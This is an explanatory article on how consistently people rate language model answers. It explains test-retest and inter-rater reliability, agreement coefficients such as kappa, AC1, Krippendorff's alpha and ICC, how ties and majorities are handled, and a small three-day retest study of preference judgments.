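# How consistently people judge language model answers: test-retest and inter-rater reliability of preference ratings

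## Preference judgments and the two kinds of reliability

A preference judgment is a person's statement that one language model answer is better than another, or a score the person gives to a single answer. Companies and research groups collect large numbers of these judgments from paid contractors, volunteers and chatbot users. They use them to train language models, rank models, and check automated systems that do the same rating work. These uses assume that a judgment depends on the answers and not just on the rater's mood. The obvious first check is consistency, meaning whether the same person would give the same judgment again and whether someone else would give it too.

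### The rating task

In the most common form of the task, the pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better answer. (Papers also call raters "annotators" or "labelers".) In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw questions from their own ChatGPT histories, each with two new answers side by side. The same model had written both answers, one with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. Participants marked which answer they would rather have received, and how strongly, on a five-point scale with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side and a tie in the middle. After quality checks, the researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people, including 148 ties.

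Rating scales vary between projects. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such data, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Other interfaces show a single answer and ask for a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down. Lambert notes that small changes to the interface may affect what people choose and that nobody has studied this well. He also reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two answers with almost the same content, which shows that a rater may have little basis for choosing.

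One project can combine several formats, and the standard historical example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors score each answer from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it (does it give harmful advice? does it fail to follow the instruction?), and then rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers yields 36. The researchers encouraged raters to tie answers of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training. Developers also commonly discard strength of preference, reducing labels such as "much better" or "slightly better" to a plain choice of A or B.

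### Where the judgments go

Developers first use preference judgments to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They usually build it from a language model and fit it to the judgments, so that answers the raters chose get higher numbers than answers they rejected. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model toward answers that score well. In the InstructGPT project, about 40 contractors supplied the labels, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues note that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

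People's judgments are also used to rank models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Developers also run smaller comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers preferred its largest model to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. Careless rating pulls such a figure toward 50%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain a result of 85%. Closer results are harder to interpret. Under ordinary instructions, the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the answer that used their stored facts in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%. A near-even split alone cannot show whether people had no real preference or had firm preferences in opposite directions that cancelled out.

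The third use is to check an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of people at a fraction of the cost. Researchers give people and the judge the same material and count how often they match. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese each rated roughly a hundred pairs. Judge and human differed on 67 of 292 verdicts. They preferred opposite answers in only 20 of those; in the other 47 they leaned the same way but disagreed on whether the gap was big enough to count as a win. Because each language had only one human rater, it is unclear whether the judge or the person was wrong when they differed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled every conversation turn, and how often the judge matched the most common human label depended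 heavily on how much the five agreed with each other. They were unanimous on only about a quarter of the items. A mediocre match between judge and humans may therefore reflect disagreement among the humans as much as errors by the judge.

### Reliability and validity

In psychology, reliability means the consistency of a measure. *Psychological Measurement*, a university textbook chapter, distinguishes consistency over time from consistency across the people who measure, and both apply to preference judgments.

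Test-retest reliability, which some fields call intra-rater reliability, is how consistently the same person judges the same material on different occasions. It is a fair test of the rater only if what is being measured has not changed between sessions. Someone who preferred answer A and then learns that it contains a false claim, for example, ought to change their mind. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people judge the same material. The simplest measure of either is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judgments match. Coefficients such as kappa and alpha also correct for the matches expected by chance.

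Raters can have perfect test-retest reliability and still never agree with each other. Suppose Ana and Ben compare the same ten pairs of answers, each with one short answer and one long one. Ana always prefers the short answer, and Ben always prefers the long one. A month later they rate the same pairs again and make the same choices. Each rater's two sets of choices match on all ten pairs, but Ana and Ben disagree on every pair both times.

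*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the combinations of high and low test-retest and inter-rater reliability in a two-by-two table. It suggests that stable raters who disagree with each other probably hold different but possibly equally valid points of view. The opposite combination, in which raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier choices, is rare because people who cannot reproduce their choices have few stable preferences to agree on. The paper foresees few cases of it other than chance, mass spamming and a shift of opinion across a whole population between the two sessions. Inter-rater reliability is therefore usually low when test-retest reliability is low, but it can be high or low when test-retest reliability is high.

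Neither kind of reliability establishes validity, which is whether a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, illustrates the difference with shots at a target, where a tight cluster far from the bullseye is reliable but not valid.

Raters can agree with themselves and with each other and still misjudge accuracy. Suppose a prompt asks in which year the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. Answer A gives 1658 in a fluent, well-organized paragraph, and Answer B gives the correct year, 1648, in one blunt line. A rater who does not know the date and does not look it up picks A, then picks it again a month later. Her colleagues also pick A. Test-retest and inter-rater reliability are both perfect here, but the judgment is wrong as a measure of accuracy. It may still be a valid measure of which answer these raters prefer, because validity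 depends on how the judgment is used.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always reads it as "informative" can be highly consistent from one session to the next while measuring something other than what the researchers intended, and repeating the question will not reveal the mismatch.

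The InstructGPT project had two further gaps of this kind. First, its labelers had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user wanted could differ from what a labeler inferred from the text. The memory study avoided this problem by having people judge answers to their own questions. Second, labelers were told to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler could therefore have reversed a verdict between the two stages just by following instructions.

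Raters judge an answer "better" only relative to the other answer they are shown. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater has picked the less bad one.

### A simple model of one judgment

We can model a rater's inconsistency by treating each judgment as a flip of a weighted coin. For a given rater and pair of answers, let the choice probability p be the probability that the rater picks answer A if asked about that pair again, ignoring ties. A value strictly between 0 and 1 does not necessarily mean that the rater is careless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference whose strength can be measured, though they warn that not all variation reflects such a preference.

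A second quantity, the lean, is often handier:

d = 2p − 1

The lean is zero for a coin flip, +1 for a rater who always picks A and −1 for one who always picks B.

Now take two independent judgments with the same p. They match if both pick A, which has probability p × p, or if both pick B, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Substituting p = (1 + d)/2 gives a tidier form:

probability of a match = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²)/2

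With p = 0.8, the two terms are 0.64 and 0.04, and the judgments match 68% of the time. With p = 0.5 they match 50% of the time, as two coin tosses do.

| Choice probability p | Lean d | Two judgments match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

The agreement rate understates how strongly a rater leans toward one answer, because the formula squares the lean. A rater who favors A four times in five has a fairly clear preference, but gives the same verdict twice only about two times in three. At p = 0.6, the agreement rate is 52%, barely above the 50% expected with no preference. These leans also determine the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any predictor can reach against inconsistent labels.

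The two choices aren't independent if the rater remembers the first and repeats it, which raises the match rate without making the preference any firmer. An agreement rate for a whole dataset is also harder to interpret because it averages over many pairs. A figure of 68% could mean that p = 0.8 on every pair, or that raters are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68.

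If two raters have leans d₁ and d₂ on the same pair, the same reasoning gives a match rate of (1 + d₁d₂)/2. Ana's lean is +1 and Ben's is −1, so their match rate is zero. The formula also explains why one corner of the two-by-two table is nearly empty. The product d₁d₂ can never exceed the average of d₁² and d₂², so if the leans don't change and the judgments are independent, the rate at which two people match each other should not exceed the average of the rates at which they match themselves.

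### The Bradley-Terry formula

Nothing so far connects p to the answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer to a prompt has a score r and the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give p = 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, a difference of 2 about 0.88, and p = 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.39. Reward models learn their scores through this formula. For each comparison, the training procedure uses the current scores to compute the probability of the answer the rater chose, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.22 if the probability was 0.8, and 1.61 if it was 0.2. Adjusting the scores to reduce the total penalty tends to raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones.

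If raters pick A over B with probability 0.8, and B over C with probability 0.8, the formula adds the two score differences and predicts that they will pick A over C with probability 0.94. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that preferences are never circular, that one number captures everything that matters about an answer, and that it makes no difference who is rating. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes that the model originally described contests between game players, and argues that reward modeling does not strictly need it, since a reward model only has to put answers in the right order.

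The assumption about who is rating matters most for reliability. Suppose half the raters in a large crowd are like Ana and half are like Ben. Short and long answers each win half the time, so the formula gives them equal scores, as it would if every rater tossed a coin. Inter-rater agreement is also the same in both crowds, because two raters drawn at random match half the time. Only asking the same person twice distinguishes the crowds, because raters like Ana and Ben repeat every judgment, while coin-tossers repeat half.

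## How agreement between ratings is measured

Researchers use the same calculations to measure test-retest and inter-rater reliability. For example, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an exact match rate and a form of kappa for annotators who answered five questions twice, and also uses kappa to compare different annotators.

Agreement coefficients measure different things, so they can give very different results without any of them being wrong. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had 46 paid annotators grade documents returned by search systems, with at least three people grading each document. Agreement on a single grade was 0.571 by one coefficient, and the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802 by another. On a yes-or-no question where "yes" was rare, two coefficients gave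 0.411 and 0.846 for the same answers.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers and match on 74 of them. Their raw agreement is 74%. Two people tossing coins would match on about 50, so part of the 74 could be luck. Cohen's kappa is the most common way to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which the two raters would match if each chose A or B at random, picking each as often as they did in their actual ratings. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

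If each rater picks A half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. With two options and an even split, the formula always reduces to:

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

The shortcut works even if only one of the two raters splits evenly. It also implies that when two raters have the same lean d, defined in the previous section, their kappa is d². Raters who pick the favored answer four times in five on every pair (d = 0.6) therefore have a kappa of only 0.36.

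*AdversaBench* (2026) uses the usual labels for kappa, calling values above 0.8 "strong" and values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum and 0.80 as the minimum recommended in many texts. When raters choose between two options and pick each half the time, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.8 to 90%.

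Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who chose the same option on an item, averaged over items. Expected agreement is calculated by squaring each option's share of all ratings and adding the squares. In the search study, annotators' picks between two systems matched 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, close to the 0.442 given by the shortcut for an even split.

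### When most choices go the same way

If the two raters still match on 74 of 100 comparisons but each picks A 80 times, expected agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19.

| | Each picks A 50 times | Each picks A 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 37 | 67 |
| Both pick B | 37 | 7 |
| They differ | 26 | 26 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |
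| AC1 (explained below) | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Kappa drops in the second column because most of the raters' matches come from both usually picking A. Each rater picked B 20 times, but they agreed on B only 7 times, and chance alone would have produced 4.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, report a kappa of 0 for two annotators who agreed 99.5% of the time. Their benchmark tests whether a chatbot applies a user's stored preference in the right situations. The annotators checked whether each of 200 pairs of test situations made a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%.

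The same annotators also checked whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One raised three objections and the other six, with none in common. Raw agreement was 97.75%, just under the 97.77% expected by chance, and kappa was −0.010. On a further check both accepted everything, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero). When they judged whether the stored preference applied in each situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. Kappa was higher here because the preference is meant to apply in only one situation of each pair, so the answers split about evenly. These were quality checks on test material rather than preference judgments, but kappa is calculated the same way for both.

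*AdversaBench* traces this "high agreement, low kappa" paradox to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. One response to it is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two options, if q is the share of all choices that went to A:

expected agreement for AC1 = 2q(1 − q)

AC1 assumes that raters match by luck only on items where they guess, and that a guess matches half the time. It estimates the share of guesses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of choices that go to one of the two options. With q = 0.8, expected agreement is 0.32, so an observed agreement of 0.74 gives an AC1 of (0.74 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.62. AC1 and kappa are equal when choices split evenly, but as choices become more one-sided, expected agreement falls in AC1 and rises in kappa.

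Researchers disagree about what a low kappa means when nearly all ratings fall in one category. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) treats it as an artifact. Kappa fell to 0.000 on some of its checks, where one annotator had given the same answer every time, and the paper relies on AC1 and raw agreement to conclude that reliability was strong. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) doesn't use kappa for its skewed sets, including one where annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items. It uses AC1 and PABAK, an adjusted kappa that for two options equals 2 × agreement − 1, regardless of how the ratings are split between them. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* treats low kappa as evidence of disagreement. Three language models labeled nearly every answer "false" in one category, and the paper takes their low kappa as a sign that they disagreed about which few answers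 should be labeled "true".

The second reading is more convincing when the rare cases matter most, as when raters look for harmful answers among mostly harmless ones. In the table's second column, AC1 is 0.62 even though when one rater picked B, the other did so only 35% of the time. But kappa is informative only with a reasonable number of rare cases. A single rejection among 200 pairs, as in *PairPref*, is too little evidence to judge whether the annotators could recognize a bad pair. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected coefficients for this reason.

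In pairwise comparisons, the skew can depend on how researchers record the choices. Suppose two raters compare a new model's answers with an old model's, and each picks the new model 80 times in 100. Kappa is 0.19 if the choices are recorded as "new" or "old". If the interface randomly shows the new model's answer on the left half the time, the same choices recorded as "left" or "right" split about evenly, and kappa is about 0.48. The left-right kappa is higher because it includes agreement that comes from both raters preferring the new model in general. The new-old kappa corrects for that shared preference, so it measures whether they agree about the particular prompts on which the old model did better.

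### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements between raters the same, whether the scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements more when the scores are further apart, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for ratings from 1 to 5.

Krippendorff's alpha also takes distance into account. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with different kinds of scale, which makes it convenient when each rater has seen only part of the material. It starts from disagreement:

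alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all the ratings.

If A in the skewed example becomes a score of 5 and B a score of 4 on a five-point scale, the raters differ by one point on 26 of 100 answers, so observed disagreement is 0.26. Expected disagreement is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Alpha is 1 − 0.26/0.32, or about 0.19, and weighted kappa is also 0.19.

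Gwet's AC2 is the version of AC1 for scales. It gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the credit on a five-point scale is 1 minus the squared difference divided by 16, so a one-point miss earns 15/16. Observed agreement becomes 0.74 + 0.26 × 15/16 = 0.984. The chance term is:

expected agreement for AC2 = T / (k(k − 1)) × the sum of q(1 − q) over all k scores

Here k is the number of points on the scale, q is the share of ratings at each point, and T is the total credit over all k × k pairs of scores. On a five-point scale, T is 18.75, so expected agreement is 18.75/20 × 0.32 = 0.30, and AC2 is (0.984 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.98.

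The same 200 scores give an alpha of 0.19 and an AC2 of 0.98. Alpha is low because it compares the raters' differences with the small spread of the scores they gave, and they barely agreed on which answers deserved a 4 and which a 5. AC2 compares the same differences with the whole scale, most of which nobody used, so it is high when the scores are always close. Alpha is the better measure for a researcher who wants to know whether raters can tell better answers from worse ones.

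Real ratings show the same gap. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, had people rate the output of a fact-checking system built on language models. Alpha averaged 0.157 and AC2 averaged 0.764 on the same ratings, and most scores differed by a point or less. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, report only AC1 and AC2, and note that six of their 18 rating items had very lopsided answers. Their figures can't be compared with an alpha or kappa from another study.

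### Ties and the number of options

When k options are equally popular, two people choosing at random agree 1/k of the time, which is 50% for two options, 33% for three and 25% for four. Raw agreement of 63% therefore corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 with two options, 0.45 with three and 0.51 with four. The four-option case applies to a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, who asked raters to pick the best of four texts.

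Allowing ties turns a two-way choice into a three-way one. The standard historical example comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. On the first turn, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%.

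Part of the increase comes from the change in chance level, which Zheng and colleagues put at 33% with ties and 50% without. But first-turn agreement still rises after correcting for chance, from about 0.45 with ties to about 0.62 without. Dropping ties also removes the closest pairs, where people find it hardest to agree. This reduced the number of first-turn votes from 721 to 479. If each vote counts equally, both raters had declared a tie in only about a quarter of the 242 removed votes. In the rest, one rater had chosen a winner and the other had declared a tie.

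Chance agreement is 33% only if raters use all three options equally often, and the instructions asked them to use the tie button sparingly. If ties made up 10% of votes and the rest split evenly between the other two options, chance agreement would be 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10², or about 42%.

Some researchers count a tie as agreement with either choice, so only opposite picks count as disagreement. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) did this for two language models acting as judges, which raised their agreement on one comparison from 30.5% to 86.5%. Excluding cases where either judge chose a tie would have given at most 69%, since the judges gave identical verdicts 30.5% of the time and opposite ones 13.5% of the time.

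Merging options has a similar effect. If one rater marks A "much better" and another marks it "slightly better", they disagree on a five-point scale but agree once the researchers reduce the labels to A or B. Agreement also depends on what counts as one judgment. In *PairPref*, annotators marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies but chose exactly the same set only 62% of the time.

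### One rater, a majority or an average

The figures so far compare one rater with another. Researchers also compare one rater with the majority, which usually gives a higher number. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs matches, so pairwise agreement is 1/3. The majority vote is A, and two of the three people chose it, so agreement with the majority is 2/3.

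That majority includes the vote of the person being compared with it, which raises the figure further. If each person is compared only with the other two, the B voter matches neither and scores 0. Each A voter is compared with one A vote and one B vote, which counts as half a match under Zheng and colleagues' rule for split votes, so the average falls back to 1/3.

With two or three voters per question, in fact, agreement with a majority that includes one's own vote is always (1 + pairwise agreement)/2, leaving aside three-way splits. The MT-Bench results fit this formula almost exactly:

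| MT-Bench | One rater against another | (1 + agreement)/2 | One rater against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, with ties | 63% | 81.5% | 81% |
| First turn, without ties | 81% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Second turn, with ties | 67% | 83.5% | 83% |
| Second turn, without ties | 82% | 91% | 91% |

This suggests that raters' own votes counted toward the majority and that most questions had only two or three voters. If so, the 90% in the last column adds no information to the 81% in the first. Comparing a rater with the majority of many other people is more informative. If each person picks answer A with probability 0.8, two people agree 68% of the time, but one person agrees with the majority of a large group about 80% of the time.

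For averaged scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. For one rater:

ICC(2,1) = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_error)

V_answers is the variance between answers, V_raters is the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. For an average of k raters, ICC(2,k) has the same formula with V_raters and V_error each divided by k. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) explains that ICC(2,k) measures how reliable the average score is and assumes that the same k raters score every item and are a random sample of possible raters. The paper notes that its result may not apply to other people because its raters were hand-picked experts.

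A high ICC for an average says little about one rater. The two are linked by:

ICC(2,k) = k × ICC(2,1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(2,1))

With nine raters, a single-rater ICC of 0.5 gives an ICC of 0.90 for the average rating, and a single-rater ICC of 0.8 gives 0.97. Groups with very different single-rater reliability can therefore all produce averages that look excellent.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and reports an ICC(2,k) of 0.996, which describes the reliability of the nine raters' average score. Individual raters were also very consistent. The correlation between pairs of them averaged 0.967 and ranged from 0.939 to 0.990, and the single-rater ICC, calculated from the 0.996, is about 0.965. Agreement this high is unusual for open-ended answers. The answers came from a very small language model, and agreement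 may have been easier if some of them were obviously good and others obviously bad. Correlation ignores differences in strictness, so a rater who scores every answer 20 points lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with them. Tiwari's version of the ICC counts that gap as error.

Which figure to report depends on how the ratings are used. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that a dataset of averaged labels should come with the reliability of the average, because the single-rater figure understates how good those labels are. They recommend publishing both. Schmidt and colleagues give both kinds of figure. Their 0.571 is Krippendorff's alpha for one person's grade, and their 0.802 is an ICC for the panel's average, in a variant for panels whose members change from item to item. The two figures are not interchangeable, and the single-rater figure is the appropriate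 one when a reward model is trained on one person's choice per pair.

### What a report must state

For two raters, the most useful data to publish is a table of how often both picked A, how often both picked B, and how often they disagreed in each direction. A reader can calculate raw agreement, kappa and AC1 from these four counts, or from nine if ties are allowed. With more raters, the equivalent is to publish the individual ratings.

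A report that omits the counts needs to give raw agreement as well as the coefficient, the coefficient's full name and any weights, and how often raters used each option. It should list the options and state how many ties there were and how they were handled. It should also state whether the figure compares a person with their own earlier judgment, with another person, with a majority, or as part of an average. If a group was involved, the report should give its size and state whether any majority included the rater's own vote.

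Agreement also depends on which pairs of answers are rated, because some are much easier to judge than others. In the MT-Bench study, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened. Agreement will be higher if researchers select pairs with a clear winner, or remove those on which raters disagreed, than if they keep every pair.

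Agreement figures need a margin of error. With 100 independent comparisons, raw agreement of 74% has a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 83%, and the corresponding kappa of 0.48 has an interval of about 0.3 to 0.65. Judgments of related items are not independent, so Lu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs of situations rather than single judgments.

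## How often the same person gives the same judgment twice

Few studies of language model answers include a retest, in which people judge the same material again later. In a small study from 2026, people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That figure depends on how the researchers chose the pairs and counted the matches.

### How a retest works

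The gap between sessions has to be long enough for raters to forget their first judgments. Someone who remembers choosing answer A may choose it again to seem consistent, or to avoid rereading both answers, even if she had no real preference the first time. Suppose a rater remembers and repeats her first choice on a share m of the pairs, and judges the rest afresh with lean d (zero for a coin flip, one for a choice that never changes). Then:

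probability of a match = m + (1 − m) × (1 + d²)/2

A rater who prefers one answer 80% of the time (a lean of 0.6) and has no memory of her earlier choices gives the same judgment twice 68% of the time. If she remembers and repeats a quarter of her choices, the rate rises to 76%. A rater with no preferences would also reach 68% if she remembered and repeated 36% of her choices.

A longer gap between ratings weakens people's memory of their first choice, but it also gives their opinions and circumstances time to change. One participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had asked ChatGPT when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon. Three days later, the presentation would be over, so switching to the other of the two suggested schedules wouldn't necessarily mean that the first choice was careless.

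Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that varied the time between test and retest. Li and colleagues (2010) had people mark which words in a sentence corresponded to which words in its translation, then retested them after one week, two weeks and one month, and consistency fell steadily. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used gaps from a few minutes to a few days for ratings on a scale, and inconsistency also grew with time. Either fading memory or drifting judgments would produce this pattern. In both cases, a retest within a single session will tend to make raters look more consistent than a retest a week later would.

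Researchers also need to hide the first judgment, because a rater who can see it can copy it. And they need to save the original answers, since a language model will usually write something different if asked the same question again.

The position of the answers on the screen also affects how consistent a rater appears. Suppose a rater has firm preferences on 80% of pairs and picks the left-hand answer on the rest. She will match her earlier choices on every pair if both sessions show the answers in the same order, but on only 80% if the second session swaps left and right. Language models acting as judges are also sensitive to order. When GPT-5.2 judged 291 pairs from the memory study in both orders, it picked the same answer on 77.7% of them.

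If a retest swaps the order of the answers on every repeat, a changed choice could come from the new order or from the passage of time. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish temporal consistency, which compares judgments that differ only in when the person made them, from order consistency, which compares judgments that differ only in the order of the answers. A retest can measure both by swapping the order on half of the repeated pairs. The difference in match rates between the swapped and unswapped pairs shows how much position matters.

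Measuring how consistently people repeat a rating also requires asking them the same question each time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate pairs of answers for overall similarity in one round, then for similarity of meaning and of form separately in a second. Comparing the two rounds can show how the three kinds of similarity relate, but not how consistently anyone repeats a rating.

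Researchers have to decide what counts as a match between a person's two judgments. For a pairwise comparison, they can require the same point on the scale or only the same preferred answer. For scores out of 100, requiring an exact match is too strict, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest allowing a difference of, for example, up to 15 points.

### How rarely researchers run one

Abercrombie and colleagues searched the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main archive of research on language processing. Only 56 of its more than 80,000 papers reported how consistently annotators repeated their own labels. The researchers acknowledge that many of the other papers had no need to report this, but the number is still very low. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation, and most of those had people judge the quality of translations.

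Even these papers often used weak retests. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little information to work out the time between the two judgments. Most of the rest repeated items within the same session, when raters were most likely to remember their first answers. Where researchers waited longer, the wait ranged from a few minutes to a year.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, write that data on raters' consistency with themselves is "completely missing" from the human annotations in existing benchmarks for judging language model answers. They contrast this with essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnostics, where researchers routinely report such data.

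Without a retest of MT-Bench's human voters, we can't tell whether people would judge its conversations more consistently than language models do. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three language models as judges three times each on conversations from MT-Bench. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. On the rest, at most one of the three pairs of runs could match, so two runs agreed on average between 61% and 74% of the time.

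In the datasets used to train reward models, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues say they could not use the best-known ones in their analysis for this reason. They accept that repeating every judgment would cost too much and suggest repeating a small subset instead.

### The three-day retest of 2026

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose between an answer written with stored facts about them and one written without those facts. Three days after the first session, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted a match if a participant preferred the same answer both times, even if their rating changed from "much better" to "slightly better".

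| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals in the last column come from a standard formula (the Wilson interval), not from the study, and treat the 75 comparisons as independent. But ten people made about 7.5 comparisons each, and some were probably more consistent than others. If, for example, results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 75 comparisons carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval for the overall rate widens to roughly 53% to 80%. This wider interval rules out near-perfect consistency, but its lower end is close to the 50% expected from coin flips.

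The gap between "much" and "slightly" is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +37 even if the comparisons are independent. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable than weak ones, but the retest is too small to establish this. The researchers nonetheless relied on the difference when testing their reward model, dropping the "slightly better" judgments and comparing the model's accuracy with the 73.9% figure.

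#### What happened to the ties

The researchers don't state how they counted a second judgment of "about the same". Under their definition, it would not be a match, because the participant no longer preferred either answer. The question arises only for the second session, because participants picked a winner in all 75 of the first choices.

If ties count as misses, the 24 mismatches may include both reversed preferences and cases where participants decided that the answers were equally good. Ties made up 18% of the main data. If a similar share of the 75 repeats (13) were ties, then participants would have chosen the same answer in 51 of the other 62 cases (82%) and reversed their preference in only 11.

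Ties also change the result expected by chance. A participant who picked at random between two answers would match an earlier choice half the time. If the participant also declared a tie 18% of the time, the match rate would fall to 41%. Correcting the observed 68% for chance gives 0.36 with the 50% baseline and 0.46 with the 41% baseline. The study would need to publish the number of tied repeats to show which baseline is more accurate.

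#### Which pairs people saw again

The 75 pairs were probably easier than average, because the researchers seem to have left out pairs that participants had found too close to call. None of the first judgments was a tie, although a random sample from data with 18% ties would almost certainly have included some.

The retest also seems to contain more strong preferences than the main data. "Much better" judgments made up 61% of the first choices in the retest (46 of 75). They made up only 43% of the main data (291 of 673 judgments with a winner), if the 291 that the researchers used to test their reward model were all they had. With that mix, the two rates in the table would average about 65% rather than 68%.

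An earlier screening step probably also made people's choices more consistent. For each participant, a language model compared 100 candidate pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the largest differences that came from the stored facts. Near-identical answers are common when one model answers the same question twice, and pairs like that would probably produce more changed choices.

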